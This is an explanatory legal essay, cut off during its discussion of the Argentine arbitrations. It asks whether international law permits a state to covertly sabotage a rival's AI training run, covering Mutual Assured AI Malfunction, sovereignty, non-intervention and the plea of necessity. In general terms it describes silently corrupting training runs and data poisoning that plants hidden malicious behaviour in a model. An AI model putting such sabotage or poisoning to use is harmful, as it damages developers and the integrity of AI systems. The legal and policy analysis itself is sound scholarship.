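# Necessity, countermeasures and retorsion as legal justifications for covert sabotage of a rival's AI training

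## What legal question does covert sabotage of AI training raise?

Covert sabotage of AI training is one state's secret interference with a rival's training run, the computation that produces an AI model and often takes weeks or months. The sabotage may stop the run or cause it to produce a worse model than its developers expected. No treaty deals with such acts by name. Their lawfulness depends on the general law of state responsibility, which determines when a state is responsible for breaching an international obligation and what can excuse the breach.

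The two excuses that come closest to fitting are necessity, where a state claims it acted because it faced a grave danger, and countermeasures, where it claims it was responding to an earlier wrong by the other side. A state that can establish neither can still use retorsion, which means measures that are unfriendly but lawful.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The question became practical in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* treated such sabotage as the normal condition of great-power rivalry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that any state bidding aggressively for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is complete. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr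 Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that builds it may lose control of it, which would endanger every other state. If the state keeps control, it holds a power that its rivals might not survive. Either prospect gives a rival reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals will do so, since large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt and very hard to protect. They point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

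A state can act against a rival's AI development in increasingly severe ways. The mildest is espionage, which it uses to learn what the rival is building. Next is covert sabotage, which makes a training run go badly without an obvious culprit. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium-enrichment equipment in Iran. Overt cyberattacks, which halt development openly, are more severe. They are followed by physical attacks on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and then by wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI.

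Part of the appeal of covert sabotage is political. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some operations would leave few overt signs and cause little diplomatic fallout. Yet they also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, because a secret threat can't deter anyone. The result would be a publicly known policy of acts that no government admits. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the law of excuses, since a government must admit an act to plead an excuse for it.

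The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that rivals could neither define nor monitor the line whose crossing triggers sabotage, and that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney multiplies his odds for three premises: that China expects a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, that China responds with sabotage, and that the United States backs down. He estimates about a 25% chance that this dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

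Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered the critics partly in legal terms. They wrote that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that the threat of sabotage can be a "proportionate and justifiable response" to it. They also insisted that the scheme is preemptive, meaning that a state disrupts a project because it perceives an imminent threat, before any attack occurs. They added that deterrence does not depend on establishing who carried out the sabotage. Both features may be sound strategy, but they make the legal case harder. A state that acts first, on its own reading of the danger, may be acting against a country that has broken no rule.

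Their essay also mentions self-defence. Under the United Nations Charter, self-defence is a response to an actual or imminent armed attack. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* (2024), the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen had already concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack on the United States. On that view, an American saboteur could not rely on self-defence.

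### From obligation to excuse

The standard text on state responsibility is the 59 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles). The International Law Commission (2007), the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law, adopted them in 2001 and published them with a commentary in its 2001 yearbook. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Some obligations also require proof of damage or of an intention to harm, but the Commission declined to make either a general condition.

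The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, which govern what follows when a state breaks a primary rule. Primary rules set out what states must or must not do. Roberto Ago, the jurist who gave the project its structure, wanted a strict separation between the two. The 59 articles therefore do not establish whether it is unlawful to spoil a training run abroad. That depends on primary rules, including the ban on the use of force, if the act is grave enough, and non-intervention, the customary rule against coercing another state in matters it may decide freely.

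Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. A head of government's secret order is therefore no defence under international law, even if it is valid under domestic law.

Attribution means treating someone's conduct as the state's own. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in that capacity counts, regardless of the organ's rank or function, so the conduct of an intelligence service or a military cyber unit is clearly attributable. It still counts under Article 7 if the officers exceeded their instructions. The conduct of hired hackers counts under Article 8 if they in fact acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state can also take on conduct that was not originally its own by acknowledging and adopting it (Article 11).

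Outside these and a few rarer cases, private conduct is not attributed to the state, even when the state's own nationals or companies carry it out. The state may still be responsible for its own failure to act. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

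An operation by a state's officers is the state's act from the moment they carry it out, even if nobody ever discovers it, though secrecy makes the act harder to prove. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal held in 1987, in a passage the Commission adopts, that a claimant must "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". Officials and journalists often use "attribution" to mean publicly naming a culprit, a political decision that may come years later or never.

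A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it, if it is still going on, and make full reparation, including for lost profits that the claimant can establish. An excuse can prevent that responsibility from arising. The ILC Articles list six such grounds under the heading "circumstances precluding wrongfulness": consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Most of them do not suit covert sabotage:

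- The target of a secret operation has not consented to it.
- Self-defence runs into the objection that Corn and Jensen raised.
- Force majeure covers events that make it materially impossible to perform an obligation, whereas a saboteur acts by choice.
- Distress concerns a person with no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care, such as a captain who takes a ship into a foreign port during a storm.

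The remaining possible justifications are necessity and countermeasures. Even if a state successfully pleads one of them, it may have to compensate for the material loss it caused, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

### The standing of the ILC Articles

The International Law Commission took more than four decades to write the articles. Its list of reports includes the sixth by special rapporteur F.V. García-Amador, in 1961, and the first by Ago, in 1969. Three more rapporteurs followed Ago, the last of them James Crawford. The Commission finished in 2001. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly then took note of the articles in resolution 56/83, annexed them and commended them to governments, without deciding on their future adoption. It did not turn them into a treaty.

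The ILC Articles are therefore not binding in themselves. An article binds states only to the extent that it matches customary international law, the rules formed by general state practice that states accept as law. The Commission described the work as both codification of existing rules and "progressive development", meaning proposals for better ones.

International courts and tribunals have relied on the text regardless. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2023) records 453 instances in which they and similar bodies referred to the articles or the commentaries, including earlier drafts, up to 31 January 2022.

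Governments are more guarded about the articles. In October 2025, the United States Mission to the United Nations praised them as useful guidance in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025), but added that "certain articles", which it did not name, go beyond existing custom. The United Kingdom's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025) called the articles increasingly embedded in practice but conceded that states still disagree about how far they reflect custom. Neither government wanted to negotiate a convention, because both feared that doing so would unsettle rules that states already accept.

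Other delegations did want a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* reports that the General Assembly's legal committee adopted, without a vote, a resolution that sends the question to the 2028 session. The Assembly itself adopted it as resolution 80/159 on 15 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly*.

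A state accused of sabotage could therefore dispute the law as well as the facts. For example, it could accept that international law permits countermeasures but deny that customary law includes every condition the Commission attached to them.

### Necessity, countermeasures and retorsion

Under Article 25, necessity is the plea that a breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful, non-forcible act that an injured state takes to try to induce a wrongdoing state to comply with its obligations. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation and so needs no legal excuse, such as refusing to sell a rival goods that the seller is free to withhold.

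| Ground | What it presupposes | Does the act depart from an obligation? | Place in the ILC Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, whether or not the target did wrong | Yes | Article 25 |
| Countermeasure | A prior wrong by the target state | Yes | Articles 22 and 49–54 |
| Retorsion | No breach at all | No | None |

The argument for MAIM draws on more than one of these ideas. Its proponents say that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival, which is a claim of peril and falls under necessity. They also say that a bid for dominance is itself aggressive. This alleges a wrong, and a countermeasure is conceivable only if the allegation is legally correct. Even a well-founded fear of a rival's lawful project cannot support a countermeasure.

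### An invented case

Suppose a company from State B is 60 days into a 100-day training run. The data centre is in State C and holds 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. The run uses 70,000 of them, and the operator rents the other 30,000 to customers from State D and elsewhere. State A's government believes that the finished model will either escape its makers' control or give State B lasting dominance. State A secretly disrupts the run, and nobody is physically hurt.

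In version 1, the run and the tenants' accelerators both stop for ten days, and the run then resumes undamaged. In version 2, the sabotage silently corrupts the run and the company loses all 60 days of work, but the tenants' accelerators keep running. At an illustrative price of $2 per accelerator-hour, the lost computing time comes to the following.

| Who loses | Version 1: ten-day stoppage | Version 2: silent corruption |
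|---|---|---|
| State B's company | 70,000 × 24 × 10 = 16.8 million hours, $33.6 million | 70,000 × 24 × 60 = 100.8 million hours, $201.6 million |
| Tenants from State D and elsewhere | 30,000 × 24 × 10 = 7.2 million hours, $14.4 million | None |
| Total | 24 million hours, $48 million | 100.8 million hours, $201.6 million |

These sums cover only computing time. They leave out wages, the tenants' lost business and the company's losses from reaching the market late. Version 2 also assumes a severe outcome, whereas MIRI points out that developers can often go back to the last sound copy of a model. But each further day that the company trains without noticing the damage would waste another $3.36 million.

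If State A's own intelligence service carried out the operation, it counts as State A's act, though State B may struggle to prove it. The training run is the work of a private company, and the company's nationality alone does not make the run State B's conduct, so it is unclear what wrongful act by State B would justify a countermeasure. States C and D have threatened nobody, yet in version 1 an installation on C's territory stops working and customers from D lose capacity they had paid for.

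It is also uncertain whether State A has breached any rule. Corn and Jensen found no rule of international law that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and compared it to espionage in that respect. They accepted that some operations against a rival's AI development would be prohibited intervention, depending on the circumstances, but thought that carefully limited ones might break no rule. If State A's operation broke no rule, it would need no legal justification.

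## Is secret sabotage below the level of force unlawful to begin with?

Three rules could make State A's operation unlawful: the ban on the use of force, the duty to respect other states' sovereignty, and the duty not to intervene in their affairs. A single act can break more than one of them. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' principal court, held that the United States had both used force and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs by arming and training the contra rebels. The court found that merely funding the rebels was an intervention but not a use of force.

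### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from threatening or using force against one another. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. An operation that burned down State C's data centre would be a use of force whether State A used a missile or a computer. France takes this approach in *National position of France (2019)*, part of a collection of government statements maintained by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. In France's view, a cyber operation violates the ban if its effects resemble those of conventional weapons.

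An armed attack triggers the right of self-defence, and the International Court of Justice reserves the term for the gravest uses of force. France would apply it to a cyber operation that caused substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage, for example by disabling critical infrastructure and paralysing large parts of the country's activity. France would generally not apply the term if the effects were limited or reversible.

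A use of force that falls short of an armed attack is a serious wrong, but the state that suffers it may not respond with force. The state that used force can't defend its act as a countermeasure, because countermeasures must be non-forcible.

The invented case probably falls below both thresholds. Losing $48 million of computing time in version 1, or $201.6 million in version 2, would seriously harm a business but not paralyse a country. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think corrupting training data is unlikely to amount to force, and they expect the same of most cyber operations that only disrupt or deny a service. They add that no state has claimed that Stuxnet was a use of force, although the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* reports that it physically damaged about 1,000 centrifuges.

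The sabotage is less clearly below the threshold for force than the threshold for armed attack. France does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. It would consider who carried out the operation, how far they intruded, what they intended and what they targeted, and it gives the example of penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities. If State B's armed forces had commissioned the model, State B could argue on this basis that the sabotage was a use of force. State A's own reasons for acting would support State B's argument, since a government that believes a model would give its rival lasting dominance can't easily call its loss minor.

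### Three views of sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state exclusive authority over its own territory. Governments accept this principle but disagree about what it forbids in cyberspace. Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* explains that established rules based on sovereignty, such as the bans on force and intervention, already restrict cyber operations, and that the hard question is whether sovereignty prohibits anything more. The answer could decide whether an act like State A's is lawful, since it probably isn't force and may not be intervention.

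On the strictest view, any unauthorised access is a breach of sovereignty. France holds that another state breaches its sovereignty by any cyberattack on French digital systems, or by producing any effect on French territory by digital means. According to Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), merely penetrating a French computer system is therefore enough. In January 2024, the African Union, which represents 55 states, explicitly rejected any minimum level of harm below which unauthorised access would be lawful (CCDCOE, *Common position of the African Union (2024)*). It feared that such a threshold would favour the states with the greatest technical capabilities.

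The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding account of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a middle position. It accepts that sovereignty is a rule but makes a breach depend on an operation's effects. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, lists these effects as physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions, such as running an election. He says most Western and like-minded states take this position. The Czech Republic has published its own list, which, according to CCDCOE, includes disruption of infrastructure with a significant impact on national security or the economy.

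The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty exists in cyberspace. Lawfare's *Clarifying Responsible Cyber Power* reports that Suella Braverman, then attorney general, reaffirmed this in May 2022. She worried that the position left the country exposed to malicious operations, so she proposed a broader reading of non-intervention. Kurosaki links the British position to intelligence work, because a rule of sovereignty could make intrusions by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, unlawful even when they cause no damage.

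The United States has not committed itself on whether sovereignty is an independent rule. In its 2021 statement, it accepted that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but it did not affirm the rule. *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning* (Wheatley 2023) groups the United States with the United Kingdom as a state that denies the rule. Kurosaki's description of the United States as uncommitted seems more accurate, because although American government lawyers first made the argument that Britain later adopted, the US government has never formally endorsed it.

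Steven Wheatley, a law professor at Lancaster University, also shows that little state practice supports any of these views. He cites a survey that found only five occasions when states expressly invoked a rule of sovereignty against one another in the physical world. Researchers who studied major cyber operations, including the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, found no victim that had invoked it. Wheatley counted 18 states, including China, that accepted the rule in cyberspace, while most states had expressed no opinion. The total exceeds 70 if the African Union's members are included, but these states don't agree on what breaches the rule.

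His reading is narrower than the Tallinn Manual's. He thinks sovereignty prohibits only operations carried out on another state's territory and remote operations that exercise government authority there, such as a foreign police force collecting evidence. On that reading, much would depend on whether State A's officers ever entered State C.

### Applying the sovereignty rule to a corrupted model

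State C's territory matters most here because the data centre stands there. State B's company owns the model, but the data centre is outside State B's territory, so State B would have to rely on effects at home. The African Union accepts that an operation against equipment in one state may breach another state's sovereignty if it causes, for example, loss or impairment of functionality there. State B could use this argument if systems on its own soil stopped working properly. A financial loss at the company's head office would be a weaker basis.

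The table assumes that State A gained access to the data centre's systems without permission and without sending anyone into State C.

| View of sovereignty | Version 1: ten-day stoppage | Version 2: silent corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (France, African Union) | Breach | Breach, from the moment of access |
| Damage, loss of functionality or interference with governmental functions is needed (Tallinn Manual 2.0, many states) | Probably a breach, because 100,000 accelerators stop working | Disputed, because the accelerators keep working but the model is worthless |
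| No separate rule (United Kingdom) | No breach, unless another rule applies | No breach, unless another rule applies |
| Uncommitted (United States) | Unclear | Unclear |

Version 2 is hard for the middle view because nothing visibly breaks. The accelerators carry out every calculation, the tenants notice nothing, and State C's operator receives its usual fees. State A could argue that no equipment lost its functionality. State C could reply that the equipment and the data on it form one system, and that a system which turns 60 days of work into a useless model isn't functioning. Some governments already accept a version of that argument. They count it as a loss of functionality when a database the equipment relies on stops working as intended.

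Kurosaki thinks the middle view offers little protection against data poisoning, the corruption of training data so that a model learns hidden, malicious behaviour. Even if such a model is impaired from the start, as a defender of the middle view could argue, nobody could demonstrate the impairment until the behaviour appeared, perhaps years later, so the law would protect the victim only after the harm was done.

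That objection is weaker in the invented case. State A wants to destroy the value of the run, and the company is likely to discover at some point that its model doesn't work. It could then quantify its loss. Under the middle view, State C would still have no basis for complaint on the day of the intrusion, but it might have one later.

The remaining ground, interference with governmental functions, adds little because a private company's commercial training run is not a function of government. It might apply if a ministry were using the same data centre for work that only a state can do and the sabotage interrupted that work.

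### The two elements of non-intervention

The International Court of Justice set out the modern test for intervention in paragraph 205 of the *Nicaragua* judgment. An intervention is unlawful if it concerns matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and uses coercion to affect those choices. Both elements are necessary. A state that tries to persuade another to abandon an AI project interferes in a free choice but does not use coercion, so its conduct does not meet the test.

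State B is free to decide whether to develop advanced AI and how to fund and regulate it, unless an international obligation limits that freedom. But the training run belongs to a company. Non-intervention protects states, so pressure on a private business counts only if it is a way of coercing the state. If State B's government has made AI leadership a national policy and relies on this company to achieve it, the first element is probably met. The argument is weaker if the government has left the industry alone.

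The court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it. Governments and scholars have since developed two accounts.

On one account, a state coerces another when it compels a choice, by making a demand and threatening or inflicting harm until the other gives way. The Netherlands takes this view, defining coercion as compelling a state to take a course of action that it would not otherwise voluntarily pursue. State A's sabotage would not be coercive on this account, because State A hasn't demanded that State B halt the run or change its policy, and State B's leaders are making the same decisions as before. Kurosaki reaches a similar result when he applies the British approach to data poisoning, because secret manipulation leaves a government free to choose its policy.

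On the other account, coercion means depriving a state of control over a matter that is its own to decide, with or without a demand. The clearest example is a foreign state secretly altering an election count. Many governments describe this as prohibited intervention, even though the foreign state makes no demand or threat. The findings about the contra rebels also fit this account, since the court treated support for the rebels as intervention without linking it to any particular American demand. Australia and New Zealand have both defined coercion in terms of lost control. Braverman did the same in her 2022 speech, and suggested that disruptive cyber operations might be coercive even if nobody could identify a particular course of conduct forced on the victim.

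The control account suits sabotage better. If State B has decided to build a leading AI model, State A's sabotage prevents it from carrying out that decision without changing the decision itself. State A also intends this result, which matters because several governments, including New Zealand and Germany, require an intention to coerce.

It is uncertain how much control State B must lose for the sabotage to be unlawful. Most lawyers who favour the control account would draw a line somewhere between tampering with one voting machine and changing the result of an election. A ten-day delay probably falls below that line. The loss of 60 days' work is more serious, but the company can start again. The African Union would set a lower threshold than most. It does not require the victim to lose all freedom of choice, and it regards even an unsuccessful attempt at intervention as unlawful.

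### Coercion that the target does not notice

Secrecy is another problem for the first account. As Wheatley explains, lawyers often think of coercion as making someone consciously act against their will, and a state can't consciously act against its will because of an operation it doesn't know about. If coercion required the target's knowledge, version 2 would not be coercive while it remained hidden.

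The election example is a strong argument against requiring the victim's knowledge. Vote tampering works best when nobody discovers it, because a government that knew of it could hold the election again. Requiring knowledge would therefore permit the most successful operations. It would also make an operation unlawful only once the victim learned of it, perhaps months after it ended. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought that the victim need not know. The same reasoning applies to a training run that State A has secretly spoiled.

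The first account becomes relevant again under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on a publicly known readiness to sabotage. If State A made it known that it would disable any bid for dominance in AI, State B would face a demand backed by a threat, even if it never learned who had sabotaged a particular training run. The African Union holds that a threat of intervention can itself be coercive. A state that sabotages in secret and never threatens avoids this problem but gives up deterrence.

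### Corn and Jensen's case for lawful sabotage

Corn and Jensen's conclusion that carefully limited sabotage of China's AI development might break no rule rests on three steps, though they say that they are not advocating such operations:

- Corrupting data will usually fall short of force.
- It need not be intervention, because that depends on the intended outcome. If the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. The source of the data, and its value to AI development at that stage, would also matter.
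- No rule prohibits cyber sabotage as such, just as none prohibits espionage.

The third step depends on the dispute over sovereignty. If unauthorised access is itself a breach, as France and the African Union hold, careful design would not make the operation lawful. Corn has long rejected that view. Wheatley quotes an objection he made with Robert Taylor, that supporters of the rule rely on "very different domains and very different kinds of activities" and find a rule where none exists. The comparison with espionage is also disputed. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that even harmless cyber spying violates sovereignty, and that the African Union's statement has made the opposite view very hard to defend.

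Kurosaki adds that the strict view is gaining support for reasons specific to AI. States that kept the rules loose to protect their own intelligence operations now own data, computing centres and models that they badly want to protect. He gives several examples:

- The British government calls AI computing infrastructure a set of "critical strategic assets".
- The Biden administration created export controls on the weights of advanced models, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and justified them on grounds of national security. The United States rescinded the rule that contained them in May 2025.
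- The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative launched in December 2025, promised to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". There are now 24 of them, including Britain and Japan.

Kurosaki argues that if these governments want to call an intrusion into their own AI systems unlawful, they need a rule that makes it so. Without one, they can't take countermeasures in response. He expects customary law to move towards the strict view, though he does not argue that Washington must adopt it.

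Kurosaki's evidence is stronger on what states want than on what they accept as law. A government can control exports from its territory without claiming that foreign access to its computers breaches international law. Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation is not in itself evidence of *opinio juris*, states' acceptance that a practice is legally required or permitted. He also notes that a majority of states can't create customary law by vote, since the practice and views of the states most affected carry particular weight. By his own account, the United States, the leading AI power, has carefully avoided taking a position.

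So Corn and Jensen's view is still arguable, but State A would take a considerable legal risk by relying on it. China, the target they have in mind, is among the states that accept sovereignty as a rule. The African Union's position makes it harder to claim that general practice permits intrusions. A government would also struggle to defend an attack on another state's training runs if it insists on protection for its own.

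Their argument also works best for operations that achieve little. An intrusion that slightly slows a project might leave the target state in control of its AI policy and so avoid breaking the rule on intervention. But State A is trying to take away State B's chance of lasting dominance. The more completely it succeeds, the more easily State B can show that it lost control over a choice of its own.

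## What does the plea of necessity require, and when has it succeeded?

If State A has broken one of these rules, it may first plead necessity, which does not require any wrong by State B. States have pleaded necessity for two centuries, mostly without success, and State A would have to meet the conditions that most of them failed to meet.

### A rule in negative form

Under Article 25, a state may not invoke necessity unless its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. Even then, the plea fails if the obligation itself rules it out or if the state contributed to the emergency. A court can reject the plea once it finds that one condition is not met. The International Law Commission worded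 the article as a prohibition to stress that the plea is exceptional and because it was concerned about abuse.

The Commission's classic example of abuse of the plea is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in August 1914, when its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. During the drafting, the United Kingdom objected in 1998 that the plea "would be open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations" (quoted in Lahmann (2023), *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*). Scholars added that such a plea favours powerful states.

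The American law professor Robert Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), explains why the plea of necessity is more dangerous between states than within them. A person who breaks a domestic law out of necessity can expect a court to review the choice, but a government decides for itself when it acts, and often no court has jurisdiction to review its decision.

### The conditions one by one

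What counts as an essential interest depends on the circumstances, and the Commission declined to draw up a list. Governments have invoked the survival of the state, the safety of civilians and the protection of the environment. Germany has said that certain critical infrastructure can qualify in the cyber context. Sloane points out that early writers on the law of nations, such as Grotius and Vattel, allowed the plea only where the state's own existence was at stake. He fears that once survival is no longer the test, a government can call almost any interest essential.

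The peril must be grave and imminent, and the state must establish it objectively. Fear of a possible danger is not enough. The Commission accepted that experts may disagree about how serious a threat is, and that some uncertainty about the future does not rule out the plea. But the evidence reasonably available at the time must clearly establish the peril, and the acting state is not the sole judge of whether it does.

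The breach must also be the only way to protect the interest, and James Crawford, the last rapporteur, took "only" literally. If a lawful alternative exists, the state has to use it, even if it costs more or is less convenient. Alternatives include cooperating with other states and acting through international organisations. Even a state with no alternative may do no more than is strictly necessary.

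The Commission also required that the interest the state protects outweigh the interests it harms, on a reasonable assessment and not merely in the state's own view. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the plea as the breach of an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". Sloane doubts that anyone can compare these interests reliably, since international law has no agreed ranking of values and no legislature to supply one. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect a government that believes it faces a grave peril to hold back because its act would seriously harm a neighbour.

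A state cannot plead necessity for breaching certain obligations. Some treaties on armed conflict exclude the plea expressly, and others exclude it by implication because states wrote them for emergencies. Article 26 rules it out for breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide. The Commission added that Article 25 is not meant for conduct that the primary rules already regulate, and gave the use of force as the main example. Belgium nonetheless invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960 and for NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. No court has endorsed either claim. State A could therefore rely on the plea with any confidence only if its sabotage did not amount to a use of force.

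Finally, the state must not have contributed to the situation. Roberto Ago wanted to confine the plea to perils entirely beyond the state's control. The Commission instead barred it only where the state's contribution is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". It remains unclear whether such a contribution bars the plea only if the state was also at fault. Paddeu and Waibel (2021), in *Necessity 20 Years On*, argue that fault is required, because otherwise a government that acted sensibly could lose the plea when one of its policies helped cause a crisis.

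### Incidents before 1997

The closest thing to an early success is legal advice that Herbert Jenner gave the British government as its legal adviser. In 1832 Portugal took treaty-protected property from British subjects to supply troops fighting an insurgency. Jenner thought the treaty could not deprive Portugal of means indispensable to "the very existence of the State", provided the need was imminent and urgent. He had given similar advice in 1829, after Mexico detained a British ship, the *Chichester*, to keep information from an approaching Spanish squadron.

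The *Caroline* incident is better known, usually as a precedent for self-defence. In 1837 New Yorkers were using the ship to help rebels in British-ruled Canada. British forces crossed the border, set the ship on fire and let it drift towards Niagara Falls. Several Americans were killed or injured. Britain pleaded a "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". By 1842 the two governments agreed that an overpowering necessity could excuse such a raid, but they did not agree that Britain had faced one. The Commission treats the incident as a case of necessity because the law on the use of force was quite different then. The United Nations Charter would govern the same raid today.

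Two environmental incidents that the Commission cites are weaker precedents, since it is doubtful that either government was making a legal plea:

- In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas beyond its jurisdiction, because unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out the herd. Its foreign minister wrote of the "absolute necessity" of provisional measures. Sloane replies that using the word is not the same as pleading the defence, and notes that the minister compared Russia's earlier seizure of British sealing ships to force majeure and self-defence. Britain accepted the restrictions, but only for the future.
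- In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil. After other remedies had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off what remained. It stressed the extreme danger but offered no legal justification, and no state protested. Governments then concluded a treaty on such emergencies. Sloane suggests that they preferred clear rules to leaving each coastal state to judge for itself.

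Canada's seizure of the Spanish trawler *Estai* in 1995 is similar. Canada called the arrest necessary to stop overfishing, but Sloane finds no sign that it meant this as a legal defence. The International Court of Justice held that it had no jurisdiction over the dispute.

Debtor states that pleaded financial distress also failed. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal accepted in principle that a state may be excused from a treaty obligation if performing it would be "self-destructive", but it found that paying about six million francs to Russian claimants would not have endangered the Ottoman Empire. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, between New Zealand and France, the tribunal called the Commission's draft article on necessity "controversial". According to Sloane, no international tribunal upheld a plea of necessity on its merits before the 21st century.

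### Hungary's dam and the cases that followed

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, with works at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and Nagymaros on the Hungarian side. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and for groundwater and wildlife further upstream. Hungary pleaded ecological necessity before the International Court of Justice but accepted that it would still have to compensate its partner.

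In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice recognised necessity as part of customary international law and accepted that Hungary's environmental concerns related to an essential interest. It also held that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already established, at the relevant time, to be "certain and inevitable". A state that fears a technology still under development could cite that passage, but it would have to show that the harm was nearly certain, and Hungary could not show this with its forecasts.

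Hungary's plea failed on the peril, and also because Hungary had alternatives and had helped to bring the situation about. It could have replenished the riverbed below Nagymaros with gravel and treated the river water before supplying it to Budapest. The expense of these measures did not excuse the breach. Hungary had also asked to slow the works in 1983 and to speed them up in early 1989, then suspended them about three months later.

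Sloane criticises the court for citing only the Commission's draft, and not examining state practice, when it found that the plea was part of custom. Four years later, the Commission relied on the court's judgment to support its final text. A state harmed by sabotage could use this circularity to argue that customary law allows necessity only when the acting state's survival is at stake. That argument has become harder to make. Lahmann lists seven governments that have accepted since 2019 that the plea can apply to cyber emergencies: France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland.

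Later courts have usually rejected the plea because the state had another option. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), Guinea had arrested a tanker for selling fuel to fishing vessels off its coast, claiming that it needed to apply its customs laws there to protect its tax revenue. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that, however essential the revenue was, extending customs law to that part of the sea was not the only way to protect it.

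In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice was not convinced that building "along the route chosen" was the only way to protect Israel from the peril it invoked, so the court did not need to deny that Israel faced a danger. In April 2020 an arbitral tribunal dismissed Madagascar's plea even more briefly. Madagascar would have had to show that inaction by its own law enforcement was the only way to protect its interests, and the tribunal considered that idea obviously baseless.

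### One crisis, five tribunals

Argentina's economic collapse is an unusually good case for comparison because different tribunals judged many of the same events. Early in 2002 the government ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and stopped utilities from calculating their charges in dollars. Foreign investors responded with claims that Martinez, in *Understanding the Debate over Necessity*, calls the greatest wave against a single host state. She counts 49 claims at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers such arbitrations. Many of them arose from the emergency measures.

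Five American investors brought claims under the same 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina. CMS, LG&E, Enron and Sempra had invested in gas companies, and Continental Casualty was an insurer. The tribunals in *CMS* (2005), *Enron* (2007) and *Sempra* (2007) rejected necessity. The tribunal in *LG&E* (2006) accepted it from December 2001 to April 2003 and held that Argentina owed no compensation for losses in that period.

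The tribunals disagreed mainly about three conditions:

- On the peril, the *CMS* tribunal found a severe crisis but not a total collapse, while the *LG&E* tribunal thought that Argentina's political and economic survival was under threat.
- On the only way, the *Sempra* tribunal observed that "there are always many approaches" to an economic crisis. The *LG&E* tribunal accepted that Argentina could have drafted its recovery plan differently, but found that it had needed a plan covering the whole economy.
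- On contribution, the *CMS* tribunal held that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. The *LG&E* tribunal decided that the investors had not proved this.

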